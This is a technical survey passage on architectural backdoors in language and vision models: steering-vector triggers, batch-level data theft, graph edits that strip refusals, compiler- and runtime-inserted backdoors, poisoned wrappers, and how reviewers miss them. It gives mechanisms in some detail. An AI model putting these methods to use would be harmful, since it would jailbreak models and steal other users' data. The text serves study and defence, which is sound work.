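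An architectural backdoor works only while the victim keeps using the altered model definition. If the backdoor's detector leaves training undisturbed, the learned weights are the same as those of a clean model. The owner can then remove the backdoor without retraining by loading the weights into a trusted copy of the definition, but it is hard to know that the definition needs replacing.

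## Architectural backdoors in language models and shared servers

A backdoor can detect its trigger more easily in text than in a photograph. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed list. The backdoor only has to check for the trigger's number, whereas light and camera angle can change every pixel of a sticker used as a trigger in a photograph. Language models also create a new danger, because a backdoor on a server that processes several people's requests together can affect people who never typed the trigger.

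### Noise after a trigger word

*Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) describes an early, simple architectural backdoor for language models. It gave text classifiers an extra module that added large random numbers to the model's internal values when it detected a chosen word.

They tested this on BERT, a widely used language model. When BERT sorted financial news into 20 topics, its accuracy was 86.2% without the trigger and 9.3% with it. When it judged whether film reviews were favourable, accuracy fell less, from 90.9% to 60.9%, because a random guess between two classes is right half the time. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. The randomness could also expose the backdoor, since anyone who submitted the same triggered text several times would get different answers.

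An existing defence that deletes out-of-place words from the input raised accuracy on the triggered film reviews to 85.0%. It edits the text rather than the model, so it doesn't depend on where the backdoor is.

### Steering a hidden layer

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden representation, a list of numbers for every token, which the next layer reads. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that adding the right vector makes a model refuse a harmless request. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues used this finding to build backdoors into vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The backdoor changes one layer:

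φ̃ = φ + s·T(x)

Here φ is the layer's normal hidden representation, x is the sequence of input tokens, and s is a fixed steering vector. The trigger detector T(x) gives 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

To find s, the attacker runs two sets of prompts through the model before releasing it. Set A shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and set B does not. If μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden representations of the two sets, then:

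s = λ(μ_A − μ_B)

λ sets the strength. Suppose a hidden representation has only two numbers, refused prompts average (1, 4), ordinary prompts average (1, 1), and λ = 1. Then s = (0, 3). If a harmless prompt with the representation (2, 1) contains the trigger, its representation becomes (2, 4), and the later layers process it much like a prompt the model should refuse.

Briglia and colleagues needed only 32 prompts of each type to compute their refusal vector. They paired every prompt with the same black picture, because these models represent text differently when a picture comes with it. In one dataset, the resulting vector made LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two models they attacked, refuse 98.7% of triggered questions, compared with 64.8% for a vector computed from text alone.

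The detector compares each token's number z with the trigger's number τ:

T(x) = max σ(100·(0.5 − |z − τ|))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and max takes the largest result over all the tokens. Suppose the trigger is token 500. For that token, |z − τ| = 0 and the result is σ(50), which is 1 to more than 20 decimal places. For token 501, |z − τ| = 1 and the result is σ(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Multiplying s by this result and adding the product to φ leaves φ unchanged after rounding. Tokens further from 500 give even smaller results. Like the logic-gate detectors for images, this detector has no weights that training could change.

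### Results of the steering backdoors

The table shows how often the trigger produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in two vision-language models. LLaVA has two figures for refusal because the researchers used two datasets.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an ordinary question about a picture | "image" | 100% | 98.7%, 99.8% |
| Call a harmful picture harmless | "image" | 100% | 100% |
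| Say that another make of car is a BMW | "car" | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Accuracy on inputs without the trigger was unchanged, as the formula predicts, since φ̃ equals φ when T(x) is 0.

The attacker has to tune the strength λ for each model and behaviour. With λ = 1, Qwen3-VL wrongly named BMW for only 0.65% of the pictures. With λ = 3 it did so for 99.1%, and with λ = 4 its text became incoherent. The attack on LLaVA worked best at λ = 2 and never produced the wanted answer at λ = 4.

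The triggers "image" and "car" are convenient for an experiment but would be easy to discover in a public service. People often type these words when they ask about pictures, so a service that refused every such question would quickly get complaints. For image generators, Briglia and colleagues chose a less obvious trigger, a Cyrillic "о" in the word "of". It looks the same as the Latin letter on screen but produces a different token.

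The researchers put this backdoor into the text-processing part of three image generators and gave them harmless captions. With the trigger present, another AI model detected violence in 27.0% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 52.4% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91.4% from FLUX.1. Without it, the rate was close to zero for all three. Automated detection of violence is imprecise, but its errors are unlikely to account for differences this large.

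Image retrieval was harder to manipulate without doing visible damage. In one test of BLIP, a model that finds pictures matching a written description, a backdoor that favoured pictures of women raised their share of first-ranked results from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of queries for which the right picture ranked first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. Adding a stronger vector at a later layer raised the share of women to 100%, and BLIP no longer ranked the right picture first for any query. A backdoor that favoured pictures of men raised their share from 30.8% to 75.9%, while correct first results fell from 44.8% to 15.6%.

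### Several users in one batch

These backdoors all affect only the answer to the prompt that contains the trigger. A backdoor can also affect other users' answers because servers usually process requests in batches. Processing one request at a time would leave much of a graphics chip idle, so the server stacks requests from several users as rows of one tensor, runs the model once on the whole batch, and sends each user their row of the output. This is safe only if each user's output depends on that user's input alone, a property called batch isolation.

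For example, suppose a model takes two numbers and returns the first plus twice the second. Ana sends (2, 3) and Ben sends (5, 1), and the server processes both together. Ana gets 2 + 6 = 8 and Ben gets 5 + 2 = 7. If Ben sends (9, 9) instead, his result changes to 27 but Ana's is still 8, so the model keeps their requests isolated.

Now suppose Ana has tampered with the model so that it calculates her final answer as:

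(1 − T)·8 + T·7

T is 1 if Ana's request contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. She gets her own answer, 8, unless the trigger is present, in which case she gets Ben's answer, 7. Ben still gets 7 and has no way of knowing that someone else has seen it.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built this attack into a language model and called it "get". Their "set" attack copies in the other direction, so the victim receives the attacker's answer. In their "steer" attack, the attacker's trigger adds a steering vector to the victim's row.

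They inserted the backdoors into Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, after converting it to an ONNX graph. The graph has more than 4,000 operations. The get and set attacks together added 19 operations and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

The get and set attacks copy data directly, so they work every time the detector fires, and Küchler and colleagues therefore did not measure their success rates. The get attack reveals the victim's answer but not the question, because the model has already processed the question by the time the detector fires. Steering can make the model repeat the question at the start of its answer, so an attacker who copied that answer would obtain both.

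Steering doesn't always work, so its success rate was measured on three models. Each cell gives that rate and, in brackets, how often the unaltered model produced the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuse the request | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

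These figures come from the best of seven choices of layer, since an attacker could also try several and keep the best. A bad choice could ruin the attack, and at one layer Gemma refused only 9% of requests. The figures measure how well steering changes a model's answers, but not how often an attacker on a busy public service would share a batch with someone worth attacking.

### Proving that a model keeps users apart

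Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program, the Batch Isolation Checker, that can prove a model is free of such leaks without any information about the trigger. It goes through the model's ONNX graph before anyone uses the model and works out which users' inputs could have influenced each number in the calculation.

Each user gets a label: 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each number, the checker stores only the lowest and the highest label of the users who could have influenced it. A number that depends only on user 2 has the pair (2, 2). When an operation combines two numbers, the checker combines their pairs:

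(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

The model's weights belong to no user and have the pair (+∞, −∞), which leaves any pair it is combined with unchanged. Multiplying user 1's data by a weight therefore gives (1, 1). Adding data from user 3 then gives (1, 3), and the unequal labels show that the result mixes users' data. A value with the pair (1, 3) may also include user 2's data, but the checker doesn't need to determine this, because any mixture in an output is a possible leak. Later operations can't make the labels equal again, since the lower label can only fall and the higher one can only rise.

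In the example of Ana and Ben, the tampered formula uses both the 8, with the pair (1, 1), and the 7, with the pair (2, 2). Ana's final answer therefore has the pair (1, 2), and the model fails the check. It fails even if T is never 1, which is the checker's advantage over running the model on test inputs. The same caution also causes false alarms. For example, a model that added zero times Ben's answer to Ana's would fail even though it is harmless.

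If a model passes, no user's output can depend on another user's input through the operations in the graph. This guarantee has several conditions:

- It covers only the input sizes that the checker examined. A backdoor could be active at one size and absent at another, so a company has to check every size it uses.
- The server must assemble and split batches correctly, and any data it saves between steps must not leak.
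- The compiler must translate the graph faithfully.
- Indirect clues, such as how long an answer takes, are outside the proof.

Passing also doesn't rule out backdoors that stay within one user's row. For example, a model that calls every car a BMW after a trigger would pass because it doesn't mix data between users.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from a collection of ONNX models on Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe at the sizes tested and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither result. The checker cannot judge a file if, for example, some tensor sizes are not fixed or the graph contains an operation that has no labelling rule. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes, and a company needs to run the check only once per model and input size.

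### Accidental leaks through rounding

Dynamic quantisation caused the leaks in the 269 models, which contained no backdoors. This common technique speeds up a model by rounding its internal numbers to 8-bit values as it runs. The affected operation chose one rounding scale for the whole batch, based on the largest and smallest numbers in it.

Suppose Ana's numbers are between 0 and 1. If her request is processed alone, the scale is 1/255, and her value of 0.5 rounds to 128/255, or about 0.502. If Ben's request is in the same batch and contains the number 10, the scale becomes 10/255. Ben's request then changes Ana's result, because her 0.5 rounds to 13 × 10/255, or about 0.510.

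*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use these tiny changes to read another user's text. The attacker shares a batch with the victim and records the probabilities in their own output. They then run the same model, trying different tokens in the victim's place until their output has the same probabilities, and repeat this for the next token.

The method recovered 99.6% to 100% of tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. With SmolLM2-135M, the largest model tested, 88 of 100 runs finished, and each token took 985 guesses on average. The tests used very small models and only two requests per batch. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same question to a commercial service 20 times, the probabilities varied even at a setting that should make answers repeatable, which might hide the signal in practice.

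vLLM's on-the-fly 8-bit floating-point mode and functions in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch rounded with one scale per batch by default, and SGLang offered this as an option. Giving each token its own scale eliminates the leak. Many servers already do this because it is more accurate and can be faster, so the safer setting has little or no downside.

### Leaks outside the model

The checker relies on the serving program working correctly, but that program can also mix users' data. In 2023 a caching bug in ChatGPT let some people see the titles and histories of other users' chats. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) caused this kind of mixing deliberately. They exploited a vulnerability in vLLM to replace the function that finds each request's stored data with one that always returned the first request's data. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same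 time, both received a greeting addressed to Alice.

Their defence, GIFT, is a separate program that records which user owns each piece of data on the graphics chip. It blocks any operation that would mix two owners' data and encrypts every result with its owner's key. The basic version reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 4.1%, and a version that also protects users from the company running the server reduced it by up to 10.7%. GIFT should also stop a get attack, because the copied answer would still belong to the victim, but Shi and colleagues did not test an architectural backdoor. People still have to help write the rules for each type of kernel, and the library covered 29 types.

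Shared servers can also expose one client's saved data to another. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports that one client of a shared llama-server, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, could restore another client's saved session in all 200 trials. The server checked that the client had a valid key, but not that the session belonged to that client. This flaw would affect any model, including one that had passed the isolation check.

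### What the attacker must control

An attacker can read other users' answers only if the server runs a model graph that the attacker has altered and the attacker sends a triggered request that ends up in the same batch as a victim's. The attacker does not choose who else is in the batch, so spying on one particular person would be difficult, but collecting whatever answers turn up would be easier. The published version of the get attack also assumes that the attacker's request is in the first row and the victim's in the second, which an outsider could not normally arrange.

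The first condition is the harder one to meet at companies that serve models they developed, because the attacker would have to be an insider or break into the systems that build the model. Küchler and colleagues think that code review at the leading laboratories may deter a rogue employee, and that the main risk is in models that third parties convert to another format or fine-tune and then upload to public hubs. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but it is consistent with the fact that a company hosting other people's models has far more files to check, and knows less about where they came from, than one serving its own.

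Some hosts run model code written by outsiders. The cloud company Exoscale accepts models that need their own code, but only from providers on an approved list, and customers can ask it to review others. Refusing such code would not keep out an altered ONNX graph, because a host can run the graph without any Python code from the repository.

A host can also run outside code unintentionally. According to *CVE-2026-27893* in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM trusted repository code for two model types from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, even if the operator had disabled that trust. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-22807* describes a related flaw, fixed in 0.14.0, that let code from a model's repository run as the server started, before any requests arrived.

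### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effect on a backdoor depends on how much the backdoor relies on them. Miah and Bi's noise module does not rely on weights at all. When they fine-tuned backdoored models on new data in three experiments, the trigger did almost as much damage as before, while a backdoor planted by data poisoning largely stopped working.

Briglia and colleagues argue that their detector would survive fine-tuning because it reads token IDs, but they did not test this. The steering vector is less robust to changes in the weights, because it causes refusals only through how later layers respond to one layer's activations. Light fine-tuning probably preserves most of that response. Retraining from new random weights would not, so the trigger would still add the same vector but would be more likely to cause errors than the behaviour the attacker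 had chosen. Logic-gate backdoors in image classifiers, by contrast, can force a chosen class whatever the weights are.

The detector that Küchler and colleagues built for Gemma depends directly on the model's weights. It adds up values that the first attention layer stores for the opening tokens of a prompt, and fires if the total is within 0.01 of a constant calculated from the original model. Fine-tuning that layer could easily move the total out of range and stop the trigger from working. But the operations that copy data between users would still be in the graph, so the fine-tuned model would still fail the isolation check.

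## Backdoors added by compilers, runtimes and wrappers

The program that runs in deployment usually differs from the model definition that a reviewer reads. Engineers usually export a finished model to a computation graph in a format such as ONNX. A compiler rewrites the graph to make it faster and translates it into machine code, and a runtime executes the result, often with extensions for particular chips. In a language model service, a wrapper also builds the prompt from the user's text and formats the answer. Someone who controls any of these steps can add hidden behaviour to a model whose source code is clean.

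Much of the rewriting that compilers do is legitimate. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model that computes ((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, turned this into 0.1·x + 0.2, which takes fewer operations. The formulas are algebraically equal, but rounding can make their results differ slightly, so a reviewer can't treat every difference between a compiled program and its source as tampering.

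### Edited graph files

An ONNX file lists a model's operations along with its weights, and anyone with the file can add operations using ordinary editing tools. In October 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a method of planting backdoors this way.

For its first demonstration, HiddenLayer added a detector for pure red pixels to the image classifier ResNet. The program that prepares pictures for ResNet rescales each colour, so a pure red pixel reaches the model as about 2.25 for red, −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue. The detector looked for a pixel above 2.15 in red, below −2.0 in green and below −1.79 in blue. If it found one, the added operations pushed the answer towards "tench", a kind of fish. With a red square in the corner, the model classified all 11 test pictures as tench, including those of a Pomeranian and a parachute.

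Another demonstration used YOLO, a model that finds objects in video. The edited graph removed the "person" result whenever YOLO also detected a cup. The attack needed no separate cup detector because the model's trained layers already recognise cups.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) applied the method to two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers calculated a steering vector from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and used it to stop the models from refusing. With the trigger phrase, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Answers took about 1.2% longer. A language model processes the whole prompt only once and then works from saved values, so the backdoor stored a marker among those values to stay active for the rest of the answer. Anyone who has the file could remove the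 refusals from their own copy, so this backdoor matters mainly when somebody else hosts the edited model.

Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, tested whether such logic survives conversion to other formats. They put it in the PyTorch definition of a model that detects people, then converted the model to ONNX and to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast execution. The logic worked in all three versions. They also compared it with a backdoor learned from mislabelled pictures.

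| Model | Clean accuracy | Triggered pictures given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Learned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Learned backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The learned backdoor had lost all of its effect, since the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer slightly less often than the model without a backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu describe the backdoor as having lost more than half its effect.

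A check of the weights alone would miss an edited graph. Schulz and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of the whole graph (a short fingerprint of its contents), so that users can compare their copy with the developer's. If the hashes differ, comparing the two graphs would show any added operations. Both comparisons require a trustworthy original, and legitimate optimisation also changes the hash.

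### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can add a backdoor that does not appear in any source code. He presented this in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), and published it as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

Thompson changed a C compiler in two ways. When it compiled Unix's login program, it added code that accepted a second password known to the attacker. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both changes to the new version. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source. Anyone who compiled that source with the malicious compiler got another malicious compiler, and nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source of the compiler or the login program.

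Only the first of Thompson's changes carries over directly to neural networks. TVM is written mainly in Python and C++ and does not compile itself, so a malicious version cannot reinsert its changes into new builds of TVM. The attacker has to leave them in TVM's source, in a ready-built copy that users download, or in the C++ compiler that builds TVM. The source and the ready-built copy are easier to check than Thompson's compiler, but a backdoor in either can still go unnoticed if nobody checks.

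### ImpNet: a compiler that inserts a detector

Clifford and colleagues modified TVM so that it added a trigger detector to a model during compilation. Their backdoor, ImpNet, is absent from the training data, the weights and the model definition.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition, which the attacker describes with ones and zeros. Positions marked with a one all hold the same value, and positions marked with a zero hold anything else. The pattern 1, 0, 0, 1 matches both 7, 3, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 4, 2, so the attacker can use different values each time.

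In text, the repeated value can be the word "and", so the trigger is a particular series of gaps between one "and" and the next. Clifford and colleagues used seven gaps of up to nine tokens, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, different triggers. The one they chose did not occur in Wikipedia. For pictures, they used a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour channels. Each of its 300 values either equals the chosen shade or differs from it by one step, too little for a person to see. There are 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, too many for a defender to try.

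The attack succeeded every time and did not reduce clean accuracy. Clifford and colleagues say an attacker could get it to a victim by distributing a precompiled model or a ready-built compiler, or by contributing a new optimisation or support for a new chip to an open-source compiler. If the victim retrains the model and compiles it with the same compiler, the backdoor returns.

Inspecting a compiled model for a backdoor is difficult. Clifford and colleagues examined an infected language model with Ghidra, a program that reconstructs readable code from machine code. One function of about 12,000 lines had about 600 extra lines. Three added functions had descriptive names that could have alerted a reader, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove those names. Reading the compiler's source line by line is more promising, but it helps only if the user's compiler was built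 from that source.

Two other defences make the attack harder without stopping it. An engineer could compile each layer separately, so that the compiler never has access to both the model's input and its final answer. But an infected compiler could pass the trigger along by copying it into an unimportant part of each layer's output. An engineer could also run every input twice, once with a little random noise, which would destroy the picture trigger. Completely different answers from the two runs would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation needed to run the model, and an attacker could design a trigger that withstands noise.

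### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit a compiler without tampering with it. They first compiled ordinary models with unmodified versions of PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. The largest differences between the original and compiled models' scores ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, and the predicted class never changed on the 100 inputs tried for each model.

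Strict equivalence between the original model M and the compiled model C requires M(x) = C(x) for every input x, which rounding makes impossible. A weaker requirement is that M and C choose the same class for every x, but engineers can check this only for the inputs they try. The attack makes the two models disagree only on inputs that contain the trigger.

Suppose that on a triggered picture, one value in the first part of the model is 10.000000 before compilation and 10.000002 after it. The attacker sets the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its result, to -10.000001. The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the original model passes on 0 and the compiled one passes on 0.000001. If a later layer multiplies this value by ten million, the results are 0 and 10, which is enough to change the answer. Ordinary pictures give smaller values that become zero in both versions.

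Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger to produce large values, searched for suitable thresholds, and then fine-tuned the rest of the model to respond. The attacker controls only the weights of a model that the victim downloads, and normally must know which compiler the victim will use.

Across six image classifiers, three compilers and two kinds of hardware, the attack succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time after compilation, and about as often as random guessing before it. The original and compiled models chose the same class for at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the models before compilation. The attack could also target a single setup. In one test, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but 10.8% of the time, about chance, in five other setups.

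Reading the compiler or the model definition would not reveal this backdoor, because neither has changed. Testers would have to examine the compiled model, which is harder because some detectors need gradients and compilation removes what is needed to compute them. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. On three models, it lowered the success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, while the corresponding rates for clean models were 10%, 10% and 1%.

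Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular, untampered models from Hugging Face. They searched for pictures on which a model's two highest scores were so close that the tiny change from compilation reversed their order. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while keeping the reversal at least 80% reliable. Compilation can therefore change the answers of ordinary models, but these triggers are much less useful to an attacker than planted ones, because the remaining patterns were still large and nobody had chosen the resulting class.

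### Malicious runtime extensions

Runtimes accept outside extensions because no developer can support every chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, which can also train models. During training, such an extension can read and change the weights and gradients between the backward pass and the optimiser's step. Extensions have less access in other runtimes such as TensorRT, where they receive only the tensors that the model passes to them.

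The attack makes a very small amount of poisoned data effective. The attacker contributes one mislabelled picture containing a visible trigger, such as a white square, and adds a faint pattern c at strength α. The extension holds a copy of c and computes this score for every training picture x:

ρ(x) = (x · c) / (c · c)

For example, suppose c is (1, −1, 1, −1) and an ordinary picture has the values (5, 5, 3, 3). The score is (5 − 5 + 3 − 3) / 4 = 0. Adding the pattern at a strength of 0.05 gives (5.05, 4.95, 3.05, 2.95), which raises the score to 0.05. The pattern is spread over the whole picture, so cropping the picture or changing its colours does not easily stop the extension from detecting it.

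When the extension finds the marked picture, it subtracts the pattern, so the model learns the white square instead. It then adds the picture to the next 200 batches and multiplies those batches' gradients by 5. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate with one poisoned picture was 0.3% without the extension and 97.2% with it. The paper's summary gives over 97% for all three datasets, but the detailed results show 94.7% for CIFAR-100 and 92.9% for ImageNet.

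The extension used the same access to leak a model's training settings, such as the learning rate. It hid them in tiny changes to the finished weights, spreading each bit over 1,024 weights. The attacker recovered the settings without error in all 57 runs.

The backdoor attack leaves nothing in the exported model's graph, so inspecting the model would not reveal it. The clean and attacked graphs both had 49 operations and the same file size. Five malware scanners also did not flag the extension, though Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners had no rules for this type of attack.

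A better check is to list the loaded extensions and repeat some training steps on an independent system. The added picture and the enlarged gradients should change the weights by more than rounding does. If engineers repeat one step in 100, they should on average catch two of the 200 altered batches. Rahaman and colleagues suggested such a check but did not build one, and warned that it must allow for harmless numerical differences.

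### Altered wrappers and metadata

An attacker can leave the model and runtime alone and change the files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026), the attacker republishes an unaltered model with a modified wrapper and modified metadata, the configuration files that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text, and the metadata contains two fingerprints. The wrapper changes the model's answers only if both of these conditions hold:

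- a fingerprint of the hidden text, computed with a secret key, matches the first value in the metadata;
- a fingerprint of the wrapper itself matches the second.

Scanning either file alone does not reveal the whole condition. Because the condition depends on the files and not on the user's input, this is hidden tampering rather than a backdoor in the usual sense.

The condition worked correctly in all tests on 15 models. The wrapper made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. For the five models in the main tests, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of answers, and in 68% to 82% after various defences. The defences probably had less effect than these figures suggest. One verified signatures on the model but not on the wrapper or metadata, so it should have had no effect, yet the rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 98% to 75%. Some of the decrease must come from how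 the answers were displayed or processed.

The attack also needs its secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper. Arif and colleagues keep the key out of the published files and supply it separately, but they do not explain how an attacker would get it onto a victim's machine.

Signing the complete bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, would expose changes made after signing, but not a backdoor added earlier by a malicious developer who then signed the bundle. A reviewer could instead look for wrapper code that alters finished answers, or compare the model's raw output with what the user receives.

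### Comparing independent builds

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, producing a second compiler that should behave the same way but has different machine code. The checker then compiles the same source with this second compiler. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation is repeatable, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit.

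Engineers could use this method to check the C++ compiler that builds TVM, then rebuild TVM to find out whether a downloaded copy came from the published source. They would still have to read that source, because a backdoor written into it would be in both copies.

Engineers cannot check a compiled model by looking for an exact match, because different neural network compilers round differently. They have to compare outputs within a tolerance, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would have rejected three of the 18 untampered builds that Chen and colleagues measured. Some optimisation tools accidentally cause much larger changes. Schulz and colleagues cite tests in which ONNX's optimiser changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classifiers examined.

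Even with a well-chosen tolerance, the comparison reveals a dormant backdoor only if the test inputs contain the trigger. It also detects only changes made after the two builds diverge. If someone has already added a backdoor to the graph, as in ShadowLogic, two uncompromised compilers will both reproduce it.

A service could run both builds on every real request and withhold the answer when their outputs differ greatly. The first triggered request would expose a backdoor that only one compiler had added. This check would roughly double the computation needed to run the model, and it could miss the attack by Chen and colleagues, which sometimes carries over from one compiler to another.

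Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of test inputs, could in principle cover every input. Chen and colleagues report that the existing method they examined handles only a limited set of compiler optimisations and checks for logic errors. Their attack involves no logic error, because each compiler works as its developers intended.

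## Finding backdoors in model code

Tests don't reveal a dormant backdoor unless they supply its trigger, so someone has to look for it in the code, the computation graph or the model's internal values. Reading the model definition is the easiest way to start. When two research teams measured how well people find backdoors this way, most reviewers in both studies missed them.

### Human reviewers

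Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral students in fields related to machine learning. In the first part of the study, participants knew nothing about backdoors. They had one minute to read each of two model definitions, then said which they preferred and why. When one of the two contained a backdoor, they chose that one 12 times out of 36 (33%).

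That figure is weak evidence about backdoors, because the two models in each pair had different designs. Participants preferred ResNet to a backdoored AlexNet by seven to three, for example, but ResNet is newer and more accurate, so many engineers would choose it anyway. The reasons participants gave are more informative. These were mostly simplicity, coding style and familiarity with the model, and the few participants who noticed the malicious code dismissed it.

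In the second part, participants learned what an architectural backdoor is and that some of the models might have one. They then had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious.

| Backdoored model | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
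| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows add up to 11 successes in 30 reviews, or 37%. (The paper prints a total of 10 beside the same percentage, and its text gives 10 out of 55, which also counts the 25 reviews of clean models.) Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models. Their most common mistake was to suspect a standard routine that downloads trained weights from a link, a reasonable worry because such weights can contain a learned backdoor.

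The backdoor in SwinTransformer relied on letters that look alike. Some variables that looked like "x" were Cyrillic or Coptic letters, so code that seemed to update one variable was using several. The editor highlighted these letters and displayed a warning, but five of the six reviewers missed the backdoor. A program that rejects unusual characters in source code would have caught it.

Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with ten doctoral students, one master's student and three people from industry. Their comparison was fairer, because each participant read a clean and a backdoored version of the same file, once for Qwen3-VL and once for BLIP. The malicious code made up 1 to 1.5% of each backdoored file. After 15 minutes, eight of the 14 participants preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern. These numbers don't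 show that people favour backdoored code, since 14 coin tosses would split ten to four or more unevenly about 18% of the time.

The researchers then warned participants that there might be a backdoor, described how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes with the four files. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

Both groups of researchers caution against drawing statistical conclusions from so few people. The time limits matter at least as much as the small samples. Model definitions often run to hundreds of lines, and a security specialist would normally have hours or days and could run the code. However, participants received the right file, which someone checking a whole repository would first have to find. The studies are good evidence that a quick read offers little protection, but they don't show how well a specialist would do. In Briglia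 and colleagues' study, an ordinary file comparison tool would have listed every line that differed between the two versions, but a reviewer would still have had to work out which version was the original.

### Language models as reviewers

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored definitions to GPT-3.5 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. Bard identified three of the backdoors and gave useful hints about the others, while GPT-3.5 missed nearly all of them. Bard also flagged four or five harmless components as suspicious in each of two clean models.

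Both of those models are long obsolete. No published test appears to have measured how well late-2026 models find architectural backdoors, so the best available evidence comes from related tasks.

*Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes one such test, which used nine machine learning research projects. Each project had an honest version and one or two altered versions, which had the same purpose but contained a change that reversed or removed the main finding. Reviewers estimated the probability of tampering and proposed five fixes in order of likelihood. The table gives results for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for people who had two hours and help from language models. The first row shows how often a reviewer would rate a random altered project as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing would give 50%.

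| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People with model help |
|---|---|---|
| Altered project rated more suspicious | 77% | 68% |
| First proposed fix was right | 42% | 38% |
| One of five proposed fixes was right | 53% | 54% |

False alarms were common. Half of the projects had not been tampered with, but Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human reviewers usually put the probability of tampering above 50%, partly because real research code contains accidental bugs and odd choices. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and usually gave a probability below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix.

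These changes had no triggers, and many were doubtful experimental choices rather than faulty code. When the change was a plain error in code or mathematics, Gemini's five proposals almost always included the right fix. Like such an error, a trigger detector is a concrete piece of code, so a model might find it more easily than a doubtful choice. But the detector isn't an error, because it does what its author intended.

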